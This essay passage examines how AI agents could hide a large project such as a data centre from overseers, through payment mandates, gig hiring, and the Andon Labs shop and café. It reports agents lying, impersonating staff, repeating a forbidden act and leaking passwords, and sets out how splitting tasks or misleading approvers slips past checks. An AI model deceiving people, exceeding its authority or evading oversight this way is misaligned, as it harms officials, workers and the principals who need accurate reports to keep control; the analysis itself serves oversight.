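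I doubt this debate matters much. A company with no humans in it would stand out as soon as it had to tell a bank or a register of company owners who controlled it, but a company with a human director who signs whatever the AI gives them would look like thousands of others.

### What a valid mandate leaves out

In November 2026, an investor named Matt Smith received 72 eggs he had not wanted. *AI Agent Can't Explain Why* (Landymore, 2026) describes his subsequent exchange with his AI agent, based on a screenshot he posted. The agent wrote that it had put four cartons of 18 eggs in a cart, which Smith had then checked out. It could find no note explaining why it had chosen four, and suggested that it had misread the photograph of his shopping list. When Smith pointed out that the list had no eggs on it, the agent conceded that it had added them for no reason.

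If that account is right, Smith authorised the purchase. An AP2 record of the same order would have been complete, with four cartons of eggs, a price, the customer's approval and two receipts. It would not have shown why the eggs were in the cart, and the agent couldn't explain that either. A Visa executive told The American Bazaar that the company would apply essentially the same test to disputes over agents' purchases as to any other transaction, which is whether the consumer really intended to make it. A customer who had checked out the cart himself might struggle to win such a dispute.

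One man's egg purchase is weak evidence of how carefully people read what they approve. But the mistake was very easy to see, and it still got through the approval step. A company that approves hundreds of an agent's orders a week will presumably miss some mistakes too, especially since server contracts are harder to read than a grocery list.

Suppose a finance director authorises an agent to rent up to $2 million of computing power over three months from any of three named suppliers. An AP2 mandate can express nearly all of that. Its standard limits cover which sellers the agent may use, which items it may buy, how much it may spend per order and in total, how often it may buy and between which dates. If the agent tried to spend $20 million under this mandate, the payment should fail, so mandates are a good defence against an agent that simply overspends.

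AP2's standard limits give much less protection if the agent has misled the director about what the machines are for, because they do not include a purpose. AP2 allows new kinds of limit, so somebody could add one for purpose, but ordinary code must be able to check whether an order meets it. Code can check that $1.9 million is less than $2 million, but not that a rented server will improve a sales forecast. A purpose field would probably contain a sentence that the agent drafted and the director signed.

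The supplier could still enforce the contract against the company, even though the plan behind it was unauthorised. American contract law generally protects a seller who dealt honestly, even if someone else tricked the buyer into signing.

Privacy rules also limit what sellers can notice. AP2 requires agents to show each party only the parts of a mandate that it needs, so that a shop does not learn the rest of a customer's plans. As a result, a supplier of computing power may see one modest order and none of the others. The total is easiest to see from the buyer's side. AP2 recommends that the shopping agent itself give users a way to manage their active mandates, but a company worried about its own agent would do better to get the list from its bank or card provider.

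Agents' own reports of what they have done are not a safe substitute for receipts signed by the seller and the payment processor, which do not depend on the agent's honesty. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) reports that OpenAI scrapped a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done. An investigator can also use the receipts to find the person who approved the spending and ask what they thought they were paying for.

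## AI agents hiring people on gig platforms

An AI agent that can order goods online can also pay someone to collect them. It could do this through a gig platform made for people, such as TaskRabbit or Fiverr, if its owner gave it a login and a payment card. Alexander Liteplo's RentAHuman, which launched in February 2026, caters to AI agents directly. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* reported 10,000 users within 48 hours, by Liteplo's count, and described the site as probably a gimmick. By December, RentAHuman's homepage, *Hire humans for any task*, advertised more than 787,000 profiles of people offering to work. It is much harder to establish how many of them have found work, and whether their customers were AIs.

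### How a hire works

Instead of reading the website, an agent can connect through an API, an interface that lets one program use another, or through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of plugging tools into AI agents. According to RentAHuman's developer instructions, the agent can then search for people by skill and hourly rate, message them, or post a task with a price and places for one to 500 people. People apply, and the agent accepts the ones it wants. The platform usually holds the payment in escrow until the agent approves the worker's proof, such as a photo, and releases the money. In one example from the instructions, the worker gets paid automatically two days after the deadline if the agent never responds. If the agent opens a dispute, the platform freezes the money until an administrator has looked into the dispute.

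It is unclear how much human involvement an agent needs to hire someone on RentAHuman. Under the site's developer instructions, an agent can open an account with only a name and an email address, without a human operator. But under a RentAHuman guide for agents, an agent needs a linked operator account before it can post anything. The two documents may date from different times. Standard accounts pay through a card checkout page, where an operator would often have to step in, though an agent with its own card, like Luna, might not need one. An operator who steps in sees the task and its price, but may know the reason for the task only from the agent.

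Two competitors try to keep the user involved. GetterDone requires the user to confirm every paid action in conversation with the agent, and its servers enforce spending caps. Human Pages tells agents to check the price and details with the user and never to make offers on their own. GetterDone's caps are a stronger safeguard than these instructions because they apply even if the agent disobeys.

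Some owners prefer to leave hiring to their agents. Futurism describes an agent called Lobsty, whose anonymous operators wanted someone to free a lobster. Lobsty emailed quite a few of the roughly 70 candidates on RentAHuman and chose a content creator in Mexico. The operators claimed they stepped in only a few times, partly because there were too many applicants to manage closely.

### Who posts the listings

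Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, analysed all 303 listings that were publicly visible on RentAHuman on February 20, less than three weeks after its launch. The median price was $25 per worker. Each listing included an account identifier that showed how the poster had connected to the site. Posters used the website for 204 listings and programmatic channels for the other 99 (32.7%), with 52 posted through the API and 47 through MCP. The true share of automated listings could be higher, since a program can also operate a web browser, or lower, since a person can use an API key.

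Mehta and Deshkumar looked for three signs that software was posting the listings. The first was posting in bursts. The busiest MCP account put up 20 listings with a median gap of 28 seconds. The second was reused templates, which showed up as clusters of nearly identical titles. The third was callback addresses, which are web addresses where a program waits to receive a worker's results. A few listings gave an address that means "this machine" on any computer. A worker somewhere else couldn't use that address, which suggests that a program had filled it in.

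These signs are good evidence of automation, but they only weakly suggest that an AI decided anything, because a person could write a short script that posts 20 listings 28 seconds apart.

The site labelled listings by type of customer, but the label was almost no help to workers in identifying listings that came from programs. Of the 303 listings, 300 were labelled "human", including, by Mehta and Deshkumar's count, all 99 from the programmatic channels. That count may be slightly off, because they also describe an API account labelled "other". The names on the listings were no more reliable, since the account with the 20 rapid postings appeared variously as "User", "Claude" and "AnalogLabor".

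Two other accounts are more relevant to the question of whose plan a worker serves. One, apparently connected to a code editor, used the names "Cursor Agent" and "User" to post seven software and design jobs. Mehta and Deshkumar suggest that a programmer's AI assistant may have been hiring people without the programmer noticing. The other account offered $90 for the design of a robot shell, gave detailed dimensions, and explained, "I need a body." If an AI posted that job on its own initiative, it was offering to pay a person to help it acquire hardware for itself. But a person could just as well have told an agent to write the post, or written it as a joke, and the public data doesn't show which happened.

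### Screening for bad tasks

Mehta and Deshkumar also had two people independently judge whether each listing was a security concern. They report a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That figure can't be quite right, because they also report 24 disagreements, which would give a kappa of at most about 0.84 and probably nearer 0.7. Even so, the two people agreed on most listings. The concerns they found included requests to open email accounts in bulk and an offer of $60 an hour to a software engineer who would pose as somebody else in job interviews and daily meetings.

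Two coders can agree about a listing's purpose and both be wrong. Both coders marked as a concern a listing from an agent called "Clawdia", which asked for someone to bring a cold drink to a particular person in Barcelona at exactly 19:30. Without the details, this sounds like a rehearsal for something sinister. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, quotes what is almost certainly the same listing in full. The agent's "human David" wanted somebody to meet him at the door of Soho House with a Pepsi. Although Krook's paper is about AI agents organising crimes, he treats the site's early users mostly as programmers, grifters and people looking for something funny to post.

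Seven simple screening rules flagged 52 of the 303 listings, with only one false positive. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote the rules after the coders had finished, then tested them on the same listings, so a good fit was to be expected. They count 51 correct flags but sort only about 35 listings into their six types of abuse. Their totals for applications, filled places and on-site jobs also conflict, so the counts of channels and labels are the most reliable part of the study.

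The rules look for features such as requests to open accounts, shared passwords, or hundreds of openings at very low pay. A fraudster who needs a hundred email accounts has to ask for them somehow, but a customer with an errand that is harmless in itself has nothing to disguise. One automated system posted seven listings for workers to phone a public library, confirm its opening hours and send the answer to a callback address. The coders classed these as reconnaissance, but a company updating a directory could just as easily have posted them. If a rule did catch these listings, it was probably because of the callback address, since none of the seven rules concerns phone calls about opening hours.

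The limits of screening gig listings one at a time matter more for detecting an unauthorised compute plan than for detecting fraud. Photographing an empty plot of land is an ordinary errand, even if the plot later becomes the site of an unapproved data centre. A rule applied to each listing separately could not flag that errand without also flagging estate agents' requests for similar photographs.

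### What the labels showed by October

In a later count by Iman YeckehZaare, which Pérez Colomé reported in October, 87% of the listings were labelled "human", compared with 99% in February. More agents may have been using the site by then, or more of them may have been labelling themselves honestly. Outsiders can't verify the labels, so they can't tell which explanation is right.

Liteplo told Pérez Colomé that most listings come from people who run or use agents, and that the site can distinguish people from agents because users identify themselves. The first claim is plausible, and it makes the site less remarkable than its advertising. Artificial Studio (2026), a company blog, reports that the German newspaper Die Zeit investigated the story of bots hiring people and found it untrue. The blog is a weak source, and some agents clearly have picked workers, as Lobsty's operators describe.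 But a typical customer on RentAHuman is probably a person, perhaps one who uses software to handle the paperwork.

That gives workers little reassurance, because Liteplo's method of telling agents from people relies on customers being honest. Even a label that always identified agents correctly would not have explained to the person who walked in circles outside Porto City Hall why anyone wanted it done. Neither Pérez Colomé nor Mehta and Deshkumar describe any listing connected with a data centre.

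### The TaskRabbit worker who asked

The best-known case of an AI hiring a person dates from 2023 and comes from a test of GPT-4 by ARC Evals, the group that later became METR. OpenAI mentioned it in GPT-4's system card, a document on the model's abilities and risks. ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* describes how much its researchers contributed, but people often retell the case as if GPT-4 had planned everything.

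The researchers told the model to hire a human to open an account for it at 2Captcha, a service that solves the picture puzzles (CAPTCHAs) websites use to keep bots out. They gave it a TaskRabbit login, a fake name, and a debit card with $250 on it. The model could not use a browser, so a researcher typed and clicked for it and described each page in text. The model wrote the job description, offered $20, and chose a worker, who opened the account.

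When the model tried to log in, it encountered another CAPTCHA and proposed handing the problem to a second copy of itself. The researcher replaced that idea with one pointing out that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs. The model then sent the worker a screenshot. The worker solved the puzzle, but the site presented another, and the worker asked, with a laughing emoji, whether the customer was a robot. The model reasoned that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It replied that it had a vision impairment. The worker sent the second answer, but it arrived too late to use, and the researcher ended the test.

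The researchers came up with the plan to hire someone and the idea of going back to the worker for help, but the model made up the lie about having a disability. Nobody had told it to make that claim, although the researchers had supplied a fake name, which may have suggested that secrecy was expected.

The worker suspected something odd and asked whether the customer was a robot, but carried on after a false answer that would have been awkward to challenge. The model hid only its identity. The job description openly stated that 2Captcha solves CAPTCHAs for a fee, and the worker apparently never asked why the customer wanted them solved.

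### Whether workers notice, ask or refuse

Newer tests have been small. In one, Andon Labs asked an office agent called Bengt to get a gym assembled. According to the lab's post, *Towards a happy future with AI employers*, Bengt hired a man named Vadim at ten times the minimum wage, phoned him with instructions and watched him through a camera. Bengt did not tell him that it was an AI or that it was watching, and Andon Labs regards both omissions as mistakes. When the lab called Vadim afterwards, he said he had known Bengt was an AI because it "sounded like a bot" on the phone. He thought it was funny and had no complaints.

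Progkids' *How AI controls people (and so can you)*, a looser retelling on a children's coding school's website, adds that Bengt had eight rejections on TaskRabbit before it found Vadim. If so, the reason for the rejections is unclear. Andon Labs reportedly found nothing suspicious in the messages, and the workers may have been busy.

WIRED journalist Reece Rogers offered himself for hire on RentAHuman. Futurism reports that he started at $20 an hour and dropped to $5 when nobody contacted him. According to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*, an agent called Adi then offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing materials to Anthropic on behalf of an AI startup. When he hesitated, the agent sent him ten messages in 24 hours and also emailed him. Rogers had a salary and could easily walk away, but someone who needed the $110 might have given in.

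People may even be less guarded when they know their boss is an AI. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) had 382 people do repeated production tasks in the video game Minecraft under a human manager, an AI manager or a combination. The AI manager gave lower ratings and cut wages by 40%, but the workers stayed as motivated and felt no less fairly treated. They reacted less emotionally to an AI's judgement than to a person's. The experiment concerned pay in a game, not the purpose of a building, but the result counts against the hope that workers will scrutinise an employer more closely once they learn it is an AI.

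Mehta and Deshkumar record 87 applications for one of the listings for opening email accounts, and 79 for one seeking help with one-time passcodes, the codes that protect online accounts. Some applicants may not have read the listing carefully, and applying does not show that they would have done the job. But if dozens of people will apply for tasks like these, an ordinary task is unlikely to put many off.

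Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which researchers post the same harmless job under different descriptions of the customer, some human and some AI, with and without a stated purpose, and count how many workers ask questions or decline. Until somebody does, it would be unwise to rely on workers to raise concerns, since Vadim noticed the AI and the TaskRabbit worker suspected one, but both finished the job.

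### What small tasks hide

Krook compares an AI that hires people to the mastermind in a heist film, who may be the only character to know the whole plan while the others are told only what they need to know. The people an agent hires may not know they are involved in a crime, which would probably also affect their liability. The AI also has an advantage that the comparison leaves out, because someone paid $25 to photograph a building need not know there is a team, whereas a film's safe-cracker at least knows there is a safe.

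A worker can usually judge whether their own task is legal and safe, but they can't see the other tasks, and a project's purpose is often clear only from several tasks together. For example, a client looking for a building site might hire one person to photograph a field, another to collect a form from a council office and a third to take notes at a public meeting. Any of them could tell an investigator everything they knew without revealing the search for a site.

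The platform can see more, since it holds each account's listings, messages and payments. Mehta and Deshkumar recommend that it limit how fast an account can post, require human approval for risky listings, and show workers whether a listing came through the website, the API or MCP. Showing the source would take little work because the platform already has that information, but workers would learn only that a program had posted the task. Even a platform that sees every task may not know what the tasks accomplish together, and it does not see the jobs that the same customer arranges elsewhere.

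Hiring people this way could get an agent past limits on its own software. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that an agent can buy physical presence, or access that depends on someone's identity. One of RentAHuman's examples is a package pickup that requires the worker to show valid ID. Gig platforms may therefore be more useful to a hidden customer for hiring someone to represent it in person than for construction. A landowner or supplier who meets such a representative still needs to establish who sent that person and whether they have authority to sign.

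### Why building work is different

Liteplo says RentAHuman's jobs are basic for now because the company is concentrating on tasks anyone can do, although customers also post skilled work such as photography and software testing. *RentAHuman*, a profile by the startup investor Y Combinator, which backs the company, mentions more ambitious uses, including supplying people to an AI-managed laundromat, though that is a much smaller undertaking than a data centre. In February, the highest price on the site was $1,000 per worker, excluding two joke listings for about a million dollars each.

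Licensing is probably a bigger obstacle than price, because an agent with a large budget could offer more. Many places require a licence for electrical work and other building trades. In California, for example, anyone who takes on construction work worth $1,000 or more generally needs a contractor's licence. Licensed contractors put their names on permits, and inspectors check the work. Contractors can lose their licence for doing a bad job for a stranger, which gives them a much stronger reason to ask questions than the risk of a poor review would.

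Building work is also hard to split into tasks that don't reveal what is being built. An electrician can't choose cables for a hall without knowing how much power the equipment will draw, and the cooling designer needs much the same figure. The plumber has to know where the electrician's cable trays run. They normally work from shared drawings, and anyone in the trade would recognise a data centre from drawings that show tens of megawatts of power and cooling for rows of cabinets. Without the drawings, workers would install pipes that don't meet, and the work would fail inspection.

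An electrician can't tell from the drawings who wants the data centre or what will run in it, and doesn't need to know either to do the job properly. A capable agent would also have little reason to hire electricians one by one, since it could sign with a general contractor, as human developers do. The contractor would find the licensed tradespeople and divide the work among them. Everyone on site would then have an ordinary employer they could name, and only the contractor would deal with the customer.

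## Shops and cafés run by AI: what contractors and officials were told

The closest observed cases of an AI directing work on a building are a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, which Andon Labs opened within days of each other in April 2026. Both are much smaller than a data centre, Andon Labs rented the premises and provided the money, and neither AI agent was trying to get computing power. But the painters, suppliers and officials were real, and most had not agreed to take part in an experiment, so the cases give some idea of what such people notice.

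### Luna's shop in San Francisco

Luna had very few instructions. SFist (2026) reports that Luna had to open a shop for less than $100,000 and turn a profit. Andon Labs wrote in a launch post, quoted in blooloop's *Andon Market*, that it had let Luna "do whatever it wanted" with the space. According to PYMNTS, Luna chose the stock, prices and opening hours, and signed up for waste collection, a security service and an internet connection.

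Luna found painters on Yelp, a site where customers review local businesses. In *This San Francisco store is run by artificial intelligence*, one of the founders told Pena (2026) that Luna had both hired the painters and designed the wall. RetailWire, citing NBC News, reports that Luna tried to hire a painter from Afghanistan and booked an early-morning internet installation without checking that anyone could be at the shop. It also forgot to schedule staff for opening day. Mistakes like these could have made a tradesperson suspicious, but a busy human client who had never visited the site might make some of them too.

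By the muralist's account, it was not clear at first that the client was an AI. The muralist became suspicious, confronted Luna, got an honest answer, and finished the job anyway. In 2023, GPT-4 had responded to the same suspicion by lying about its eyesight, so a contractor who asks can't know in advance whether an agent will answer honestly.

The muralist could have learned that the client was an AI and still not known who owned the shop. The shop's website is very open about the AI but wrong about the owner. It describes Andon Market as San Francisco's first "AI-owned" shop, and Luna adds, "I own this store." Andon Labs owns it, as Luna itself told Sherwood News. A supplier who read only the website would know that an AI was in charge but be wrong about who was responsible for the bills.

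Job applicants learned less than customers did. Luna held about 20 video interviews of five to 15 minutes, with its camera off. RetailWire reports that Luna did most of the talking, offered jobs to about half the applicants, and did not disclose that it was an AI unless somebody asked. Its stated reason was that mentioning this in the advert "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". A human recruiter might withhold an unattractive fact for the same reason, and Luna did so without having any sinister plan to hide.

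People had to step in at a few points. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told USA Today that humans had to sign the lease, Moneywise reports. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) says the shop's two full-time workers are legally employees of Andon Labs, with guaranteed pay. People at Andon Labs also reviewed and carried out the dismissal in August. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) adds that Luna had spent months giving the worker warnings and extra training, and that Petersson thought a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

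Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the shop was Luna's doing. When sceptics on the website Hacker News asked for logs that separated its decisions from those of humans, Luna instead posted a list of examples on Andon Market's site. It wrote that no human had approved its orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, its deals with artists or its changes to the staff schedule. That may well be true, but Luna has also claimed to have signed the lease, so its account is weak evidence. Andon Labs could settle the matter by publishing the logs.

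### Mona's café in Stockholm

Mona, the agent in Stockholm, dealt with more officials. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports that Andon Labs signed the lease and sent it to Mona, which turned it into a prioritized task list. The tasks included registering a food business, getting the landlord's approvals and paying a $13,000 deposit on time. Mona also arranged the internet and electricity and obtained permits for food handling and outdoor seating, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026). The electricity contract runs for three years, according to Qahwa World's *Two Weeks Into the AI-Run Cafe Experiment*.

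A café's electricity contract is routine, unlike an application to connect a data centre, but this one has already outlasted the model that arranged it. Mona began on Google's Gemini, and by June Andon Labs had switched it to OpenAI's GPT 5.5 to compare the two, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026). Kajetan Grzelczak, a barista, found the earlier Mona relaxed, while the new one double-checked the stock down to the box and asked why a table had not ordered cinnamon buns.

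This weakens the objection that an AI could not pursue a building project for years because its owner would replace the model long before the building opened. A new model can evidently take over an old one's contracts, staff and name. That happened here because Andon Labs wanted the café to continue and gave the new model the same job. A goal the first model had hidden would not have passed on so easily.

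#### The seating permit

In Stockholm, Mona applied to the police for permission to put tables outside. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' own account of the application. The police website did not require BankID, the electronic ID most Swedish adults use to log in to banks and public services. Mona submitted a sketch of the seating area that it had generated without ever having seen the street. The police sent it back for revision, and Mona eventually got the permit.

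The police noticed that the sketch was bad, but nothing in Andon Labs' account suggests they realised an AI had drawn it. A human applicant who had never visited the street could have sent one just as bad. A BankID login would have shown the police only the name of whoever logged in, not that an AI had made the sketch. But it would have put an identifiable person on the application, and that person might have looked at the sketch before it was sent.

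#### The emails in other people's names

PYMNTS reports a more serious case, in which Mona posed as an Andon Labs employee in emails to the city's alcohol licensing department because it reasoned that officials would respond faster to a human name. Andon Labs told it to stop, but Mona did it again under a different employee's name.

PYMNTS bases its article largely on a post that Andon Labs published on May 4. The lab runs these businesses to find out how agents fail, so it has some interest in making a failure into a good story. But it gains little from admitting that its software misled a licensing authority twice, so the episode is probably real. PYMNTS does not report whether the officials noticed.

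Luna had left out that it was an AI, whereas Mona gave officials false information about who was writing to them. The two employees were real and worked for the company that wanted the licence, so looking them up would have revealed nothing odd, but a phone call to either of them would have exposed the deception. The officials did know which company they were dealing with, since Mona concealed only that the writer was an AI.

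The second set of emails also shows how little effect an instruction can have. Andon Labs had wanted the café to get its permits, but after the first incident it had clearly not approved this method. Mona seems to have continued simply to get faster replies. Software that let Mona send emails only under its own name would have been a better safeguard than telling it not to use anyone else's.

#### What the staff and customers knew

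Mona was much more open when it hired people. It disclosed in the first line of its LinkedIn job advert that an AI was doing the hiring, according to Nextgov/FCW. About 30 people applied anyway, some with PhDs. Mona preferred Grzelczak, who had made coffee for four years. He dressed up for the Zoom interview, but there was only a voice on the call.

This counts against Luna's theory that disclosure would drive good applicants away. The evidence is only one advert, in a different city, and working for an AI is still novel enough to attract people who would not normally want a café job. But Luna does not seem to have tested the theory before acting on it.

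Customers can also read on a large screen that the café is an experiment by Andon Labs, and see its accounts, according to Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* Lichtenberg reports that Petersson is proud the café passed an inspection by Sweden's labour protection authorities. Since the café does not hide that its manager is an AI, and Andon Labs is the legal employer, the inspection did not test whether officials could detect an AI running a business.

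#### Mistakes and money

Suppliers had reason to wonder about their customer. Mona missed its main wholesaler's ordering deadline five times and placed ten orders with another supplier within 48 hours. It bought 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When it suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, the staff explained that the eggs would probably explode. When Mona noticed a mistake, it often sent the supplier several emails with the subject line "EMERGENCY". It also arranged a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday, overlooking that the driver had no key or door code.

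Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, objects that experiments like this waste the time of people who never agreed to take part. He thinks a human should approve an agent's outgoing messages whenever they affect outsiders. This check would probably have stopped the false names and the invented sketch, but Andon Labs would have learned less about what an unsupervised agent does, which is the purpose of the experiment. I think Willison is right about the officials at least. Andon Labs could have arranged the test with the licensing department beforehand without telling the individual staff, much as companies test their employees with fake phishing emails.

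Petersson told Fortune that agents do better in simpler businesses, and that contractors and regulators make shops and cafés messier. Before a Fortune conference, about 25 of the magazine's journalists asked another Andon Labs agent, Vendo, to buy supplies for the event. Vendo lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they were not, and ordered everything in a rush the night before. A data centre would involve thousands of orders at once. These agents ran on models from the first half of 2026 or earlier, so their mistakes are a poor guide to what later models can do. Still, nobody has yet seen an AI direct a complicated building project well.

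The café has also lost money. Mona started with 300,000 kronor, about $28,000, and had 18,486 kronor left when Nextgov/FCW visited in June. PBS puts the starting budget at just over $21,000 and reports that much of it went on one-time setup costs. In the first two weeks Mona brought in 44,000 kronor, including $952 from a customer who bought 300 coffees to give away and $317 from a startup that had a pastry named after it. By November the novelty had apparently worn off. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports that customers made fewer than ten purchases on most days and that the cost of running the AI matched or exceeded revenue on many days.

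An agent in Mona's position could not save up for a server, let alone a hall full of them. Luna had not made a profit by August either. Cafés and shops are hard businesses for people too, and an agent that sold software would have no food to waste. Petersson doubts that humans could run Andon Labs' vending machine much better, though he is describing his own company's product. Still, neither Mona's business nor Luna's supports the idea that an AI could easily pay for its own expansion by trading.

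### Cass and the nine o'clock deadline

Unlike Andon Labs' agents, an agent called Cass was at risk of being switched off. Hannah Fry, a mathematician at Cambridge, built it with the software engineer Brendan Maginnis, using OpenClaw, a free program for running agents. Fry released a video about the experiment in May 2026, as Status-Q's *Hannah Fry tries an AI agent* (2026) noted at the time. Human Resources Director's *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (2026) gives a fuller written account from November. Cass could send emails, post on social media and spend money with a payment card, and its trial lasted about two weeks.

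Fry's team asked Cass to sell novelty mugs, and it designed one with a programmer's joke on it and opened an online shop without being shown how. The team then said they would switch Cass off and erase its memory if it had not sold a mug by 9 a.m. Cass sent out many messages and posts but sold nothing. It pitched the mug to the Science Museum in London and emailed a newspaper's technology editor, explaining that it was an AI and what would happen to it at 9 a.m.

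The experimenters had supplied the threat, the deadline and the only way out, and selling mugs was already Cass's job. An agent that did not care whether it continued to exist, but tried hard to do as it was told, could have sent much the same emails as one trying to survive. To tell the difference, Fry's team would have needed to run the shop again with the same sales target and no threat. Fry admitted to not quite knowing what to make of the result.

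An earlier, more routine task is better evidence that Cass would exceed its instructions, because nobody had threatened it. Fry's team had asked it to report a pothole in the London borough of Greenwich. Cass complained to the council, then also wrote to Fry's member of Parliament and signed the letter with Fry's name. According to Gadget Review's *AI Agent Gets Credit Card Access, Immediately Leaks Passwords, Fails Spectacularly*, it did this without permission and from its own email address. The letter would have passed for a constituent's complaint unless someone in the MP's office noticed that the name and the address did not match.

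Cass was also bad at checking who was talking to it. In a group chat, the team introduced an engineer called George and told Cass not to share anything sensitive with him. George was Fry, using another phone. He claimed that someone was about to wipe Cass's memory, and that Cass could restore it only by revealing everything. Cass gave him its usernames, passwords and access keys, then posted them on a public website.

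A contractor who had confirmed that Cass worked for Fry would therefore have known who its principal was that morning, but by the afternoon anyone with those passwords could have been sending instructions from its accounts. Some agents are harder to fool. Vendo rejected a request backed by a forged letter on hotel notepaper. It also refused when one of the journalists asked it to shut itself down and hand control to a human. An agent that let any customer switch it off would be easy to sabotage, so that refusal is less alarming than it sounds. Vendo's owners would still need to know whether it would have obeyed the same request from them.

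### Which checks revealed an AI

The people who dealt with Luna, Mona and Cass had different information, and only some of it could have shown them that the other party was software.

| Contact | What the other side had to go on | Did it reveal the AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Luna: shop lease | A human signature | No, but it put a responsible person on record |
| Luna: job interviews | A call with no picture | Only if the applicant asked |
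| Luna: mural | The muralist's own question | Yes |
| Mona: barista job | The first line of the advert | Yes, because Mona disclosed it |
| Mona: outdoor seating | An online form without BankID, and a sketch | No. The police found only that the sketch was wrong |
| Mona: alcohol licence | The name on an email | No. The name was false |
| Cass: letter to an MP | Fry's name and Cass's email address | Not directly, though the two did not match |
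| Cass: newspaper editor | Cass's own explanation | Yes, because Cass disclosed it |
| Cass: buying paperclips | Automatic anti-bot checks | Yes. They blocked the purchase |

Only the anti-bot checks detected software without relying on it to identify itself honestly. They stopped Cass from buying 50 paperclips at a good price it had found, and it ran up more than $100 in AI costs trying to get past them. But these checks are already becoming less useful as a warning, because shops now want AI customers and payment companies are building ways to let approved ones in. The checks also don't work by email or phone, which is how Luna and Mona dealt with most people.

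Asking took little effort, and it worked for the muralist. But it only works if the agent tells the truth. Mona did so in its job advert but not in its emails to the licensing department, so officials can't assume that an agent that is honest with applicants will also be honest with them.

The lease was the most useful check of whose plan the shop served, even though it gave no information about Luna, because it led to people who could be asked what they had approved. In this case they knew what they had approved, but their signatures alone would not have shown that.

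Nobody in these cases seems to have asked what the project as a whole was for. They had little reason to, since a café's purpose is obvious to a landlord. A customer who wants a hall with enough electricity for a town should expect more questions, at least from the electricity supplier.

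## How a data centre gets built, and who sees the whole plan

Building a data centre involves dozens of companies and public bodies, and most need to know only enough to do their own part. Normally only the developer, the company that starts the project, has all the documents. It may plan to use the data centre itself or rent it to a tenant. The others involved can learn a great deal about the building, but few learn what its machines will do, and nobody can check that until the machines are running.

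### The stages of a project

Finance usually comes first. The developer's board approves a budget, and a lender studies a forecast of costs and income. If a tenant will rent the hall, the rent repays the loan, so the lender mostly wants to see the signed lease, which shows who is supposed to pay and for how long. An insurer learns what the building and its equipment would cost to replace. The lender and insurer can both do much of their work with "AI computing" as the only description of the building's purpose.

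The landowner signs a lease, a sale contract or an option, which gives the other party the right to buy the land at an agreed price before a certain date. The landowner knows the name of the company in the contract, which may be an unfamiliar subsidiary, and often has to keep even that name confidential.

The local planning authority decides whether a data centre can be built on the site. Its file covers the building's size, traffic, noise, water use and backup generators. Planning rules mostly concern effects on the land and the neighbours, so officials have little reason to ask whose programs will run there.

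Getting electricity often takes longest. An interconnection request is an application to a utility or grid operator to connect a large new user of electricity. It gives the location, the number of megawatts and the date. The utility studies whether its lines and substations can carry the load, then offers an agreement with a price and usually a deposit. Grid operators have tightened the equivalent rules for new power plants. At PJM, a large American grid operator, power plant developers must commit money and prove that they control the site before they can join the queue, according to ENR's *Grid Operator PJM Interconnection Aims Changes to Speed New Capacity Adds*. Requirements like these discourage speculators, but a serious applicant can still be wrong about what the electricity is for.

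Engineers turn the power requirement into drawings, and a licensed engineer signs them. The engineers can tell that the hall is for AI from the power each rack, or cabinet, needs. One rack of Nvidia's AI training chips draws 120 to 140 kilowatts, according to Quartz (2026), whereas a rack of ordinary business servers might draw ten.

Transformers, switchgear and cooling equipment can take many months to arrive, so developers often order them before the drawings are complete. The manufacturer gets a specification, a delivery date and an address. Building's *Power availability cited as major barrier in survey of data centre sector* reports that 83% of surveyed experts thought the supply chain was not well equipped to deliver the advanced cooling that AI halls need. A manufacturer with too many orders can insist on a deposit, but it can make a pump without knowing why the customer wants it.

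The general contractor has the full drawings and schedule, and hires the specialist trades. Turner & Townsend's *Data centre construction cost trends* estimates that electrical work makes up 48% of the construction cost of a liquid-cooled data centre in the United States, cooling and other mechanical work 33%, and the shell and architecture only 9%. Most of the construction money therefore goes to electrical and mechanical contractors, who can tell what sort of building it is.

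The chip seller knows how many chips it is sending and to which company and address, and it may ask what they are for. Commissioning specialists test the power and cooling, often using large electric heaters called load banks in place of servers. They can certify that the hall works at full load before any chip has run a program.

Once the hall is operating, technicians replace failed parts. System administrators can see which accounts run which jobs, and their logs are the first records that anyone could compare with the purpose given to the board or the lender. By then the developer has spent nearly all the construction money.

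### A 2-megawatt hall in a warehouse

Suppose a company leases a warehouse and fits out a server hall with a 2-megawatt electricity supply. A common rule of thumb is 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, so the hall could power 1,000 chips. That rule was about right for the H100. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.3 per chip. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that switches and other computing equipment add 14% to the servers' power, and that cooling and losses multiply the total by 1.4 at peak load. The result is 2.0 kilowatts per chip.

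Newer chips use more power. Nvidia's 120-to-140-kilowatt racks hold 72 chips each, so with the same allowances each chip needs about 2.7 to 3.1 kilowatts, and the hall could power about 650 to 750 of them. Racks of the next generation, Vera Rubin, draw about 190 to 230 kilowatts each, according to Hashrate Index. Nvidia's *Vera Rubin NVL72* describes them as in full production. The hall could power only five or six of these racks, or roughly 400 chips. It might power slightly more in practice, because these racks can be cooled with warmer water and often need no chillers.

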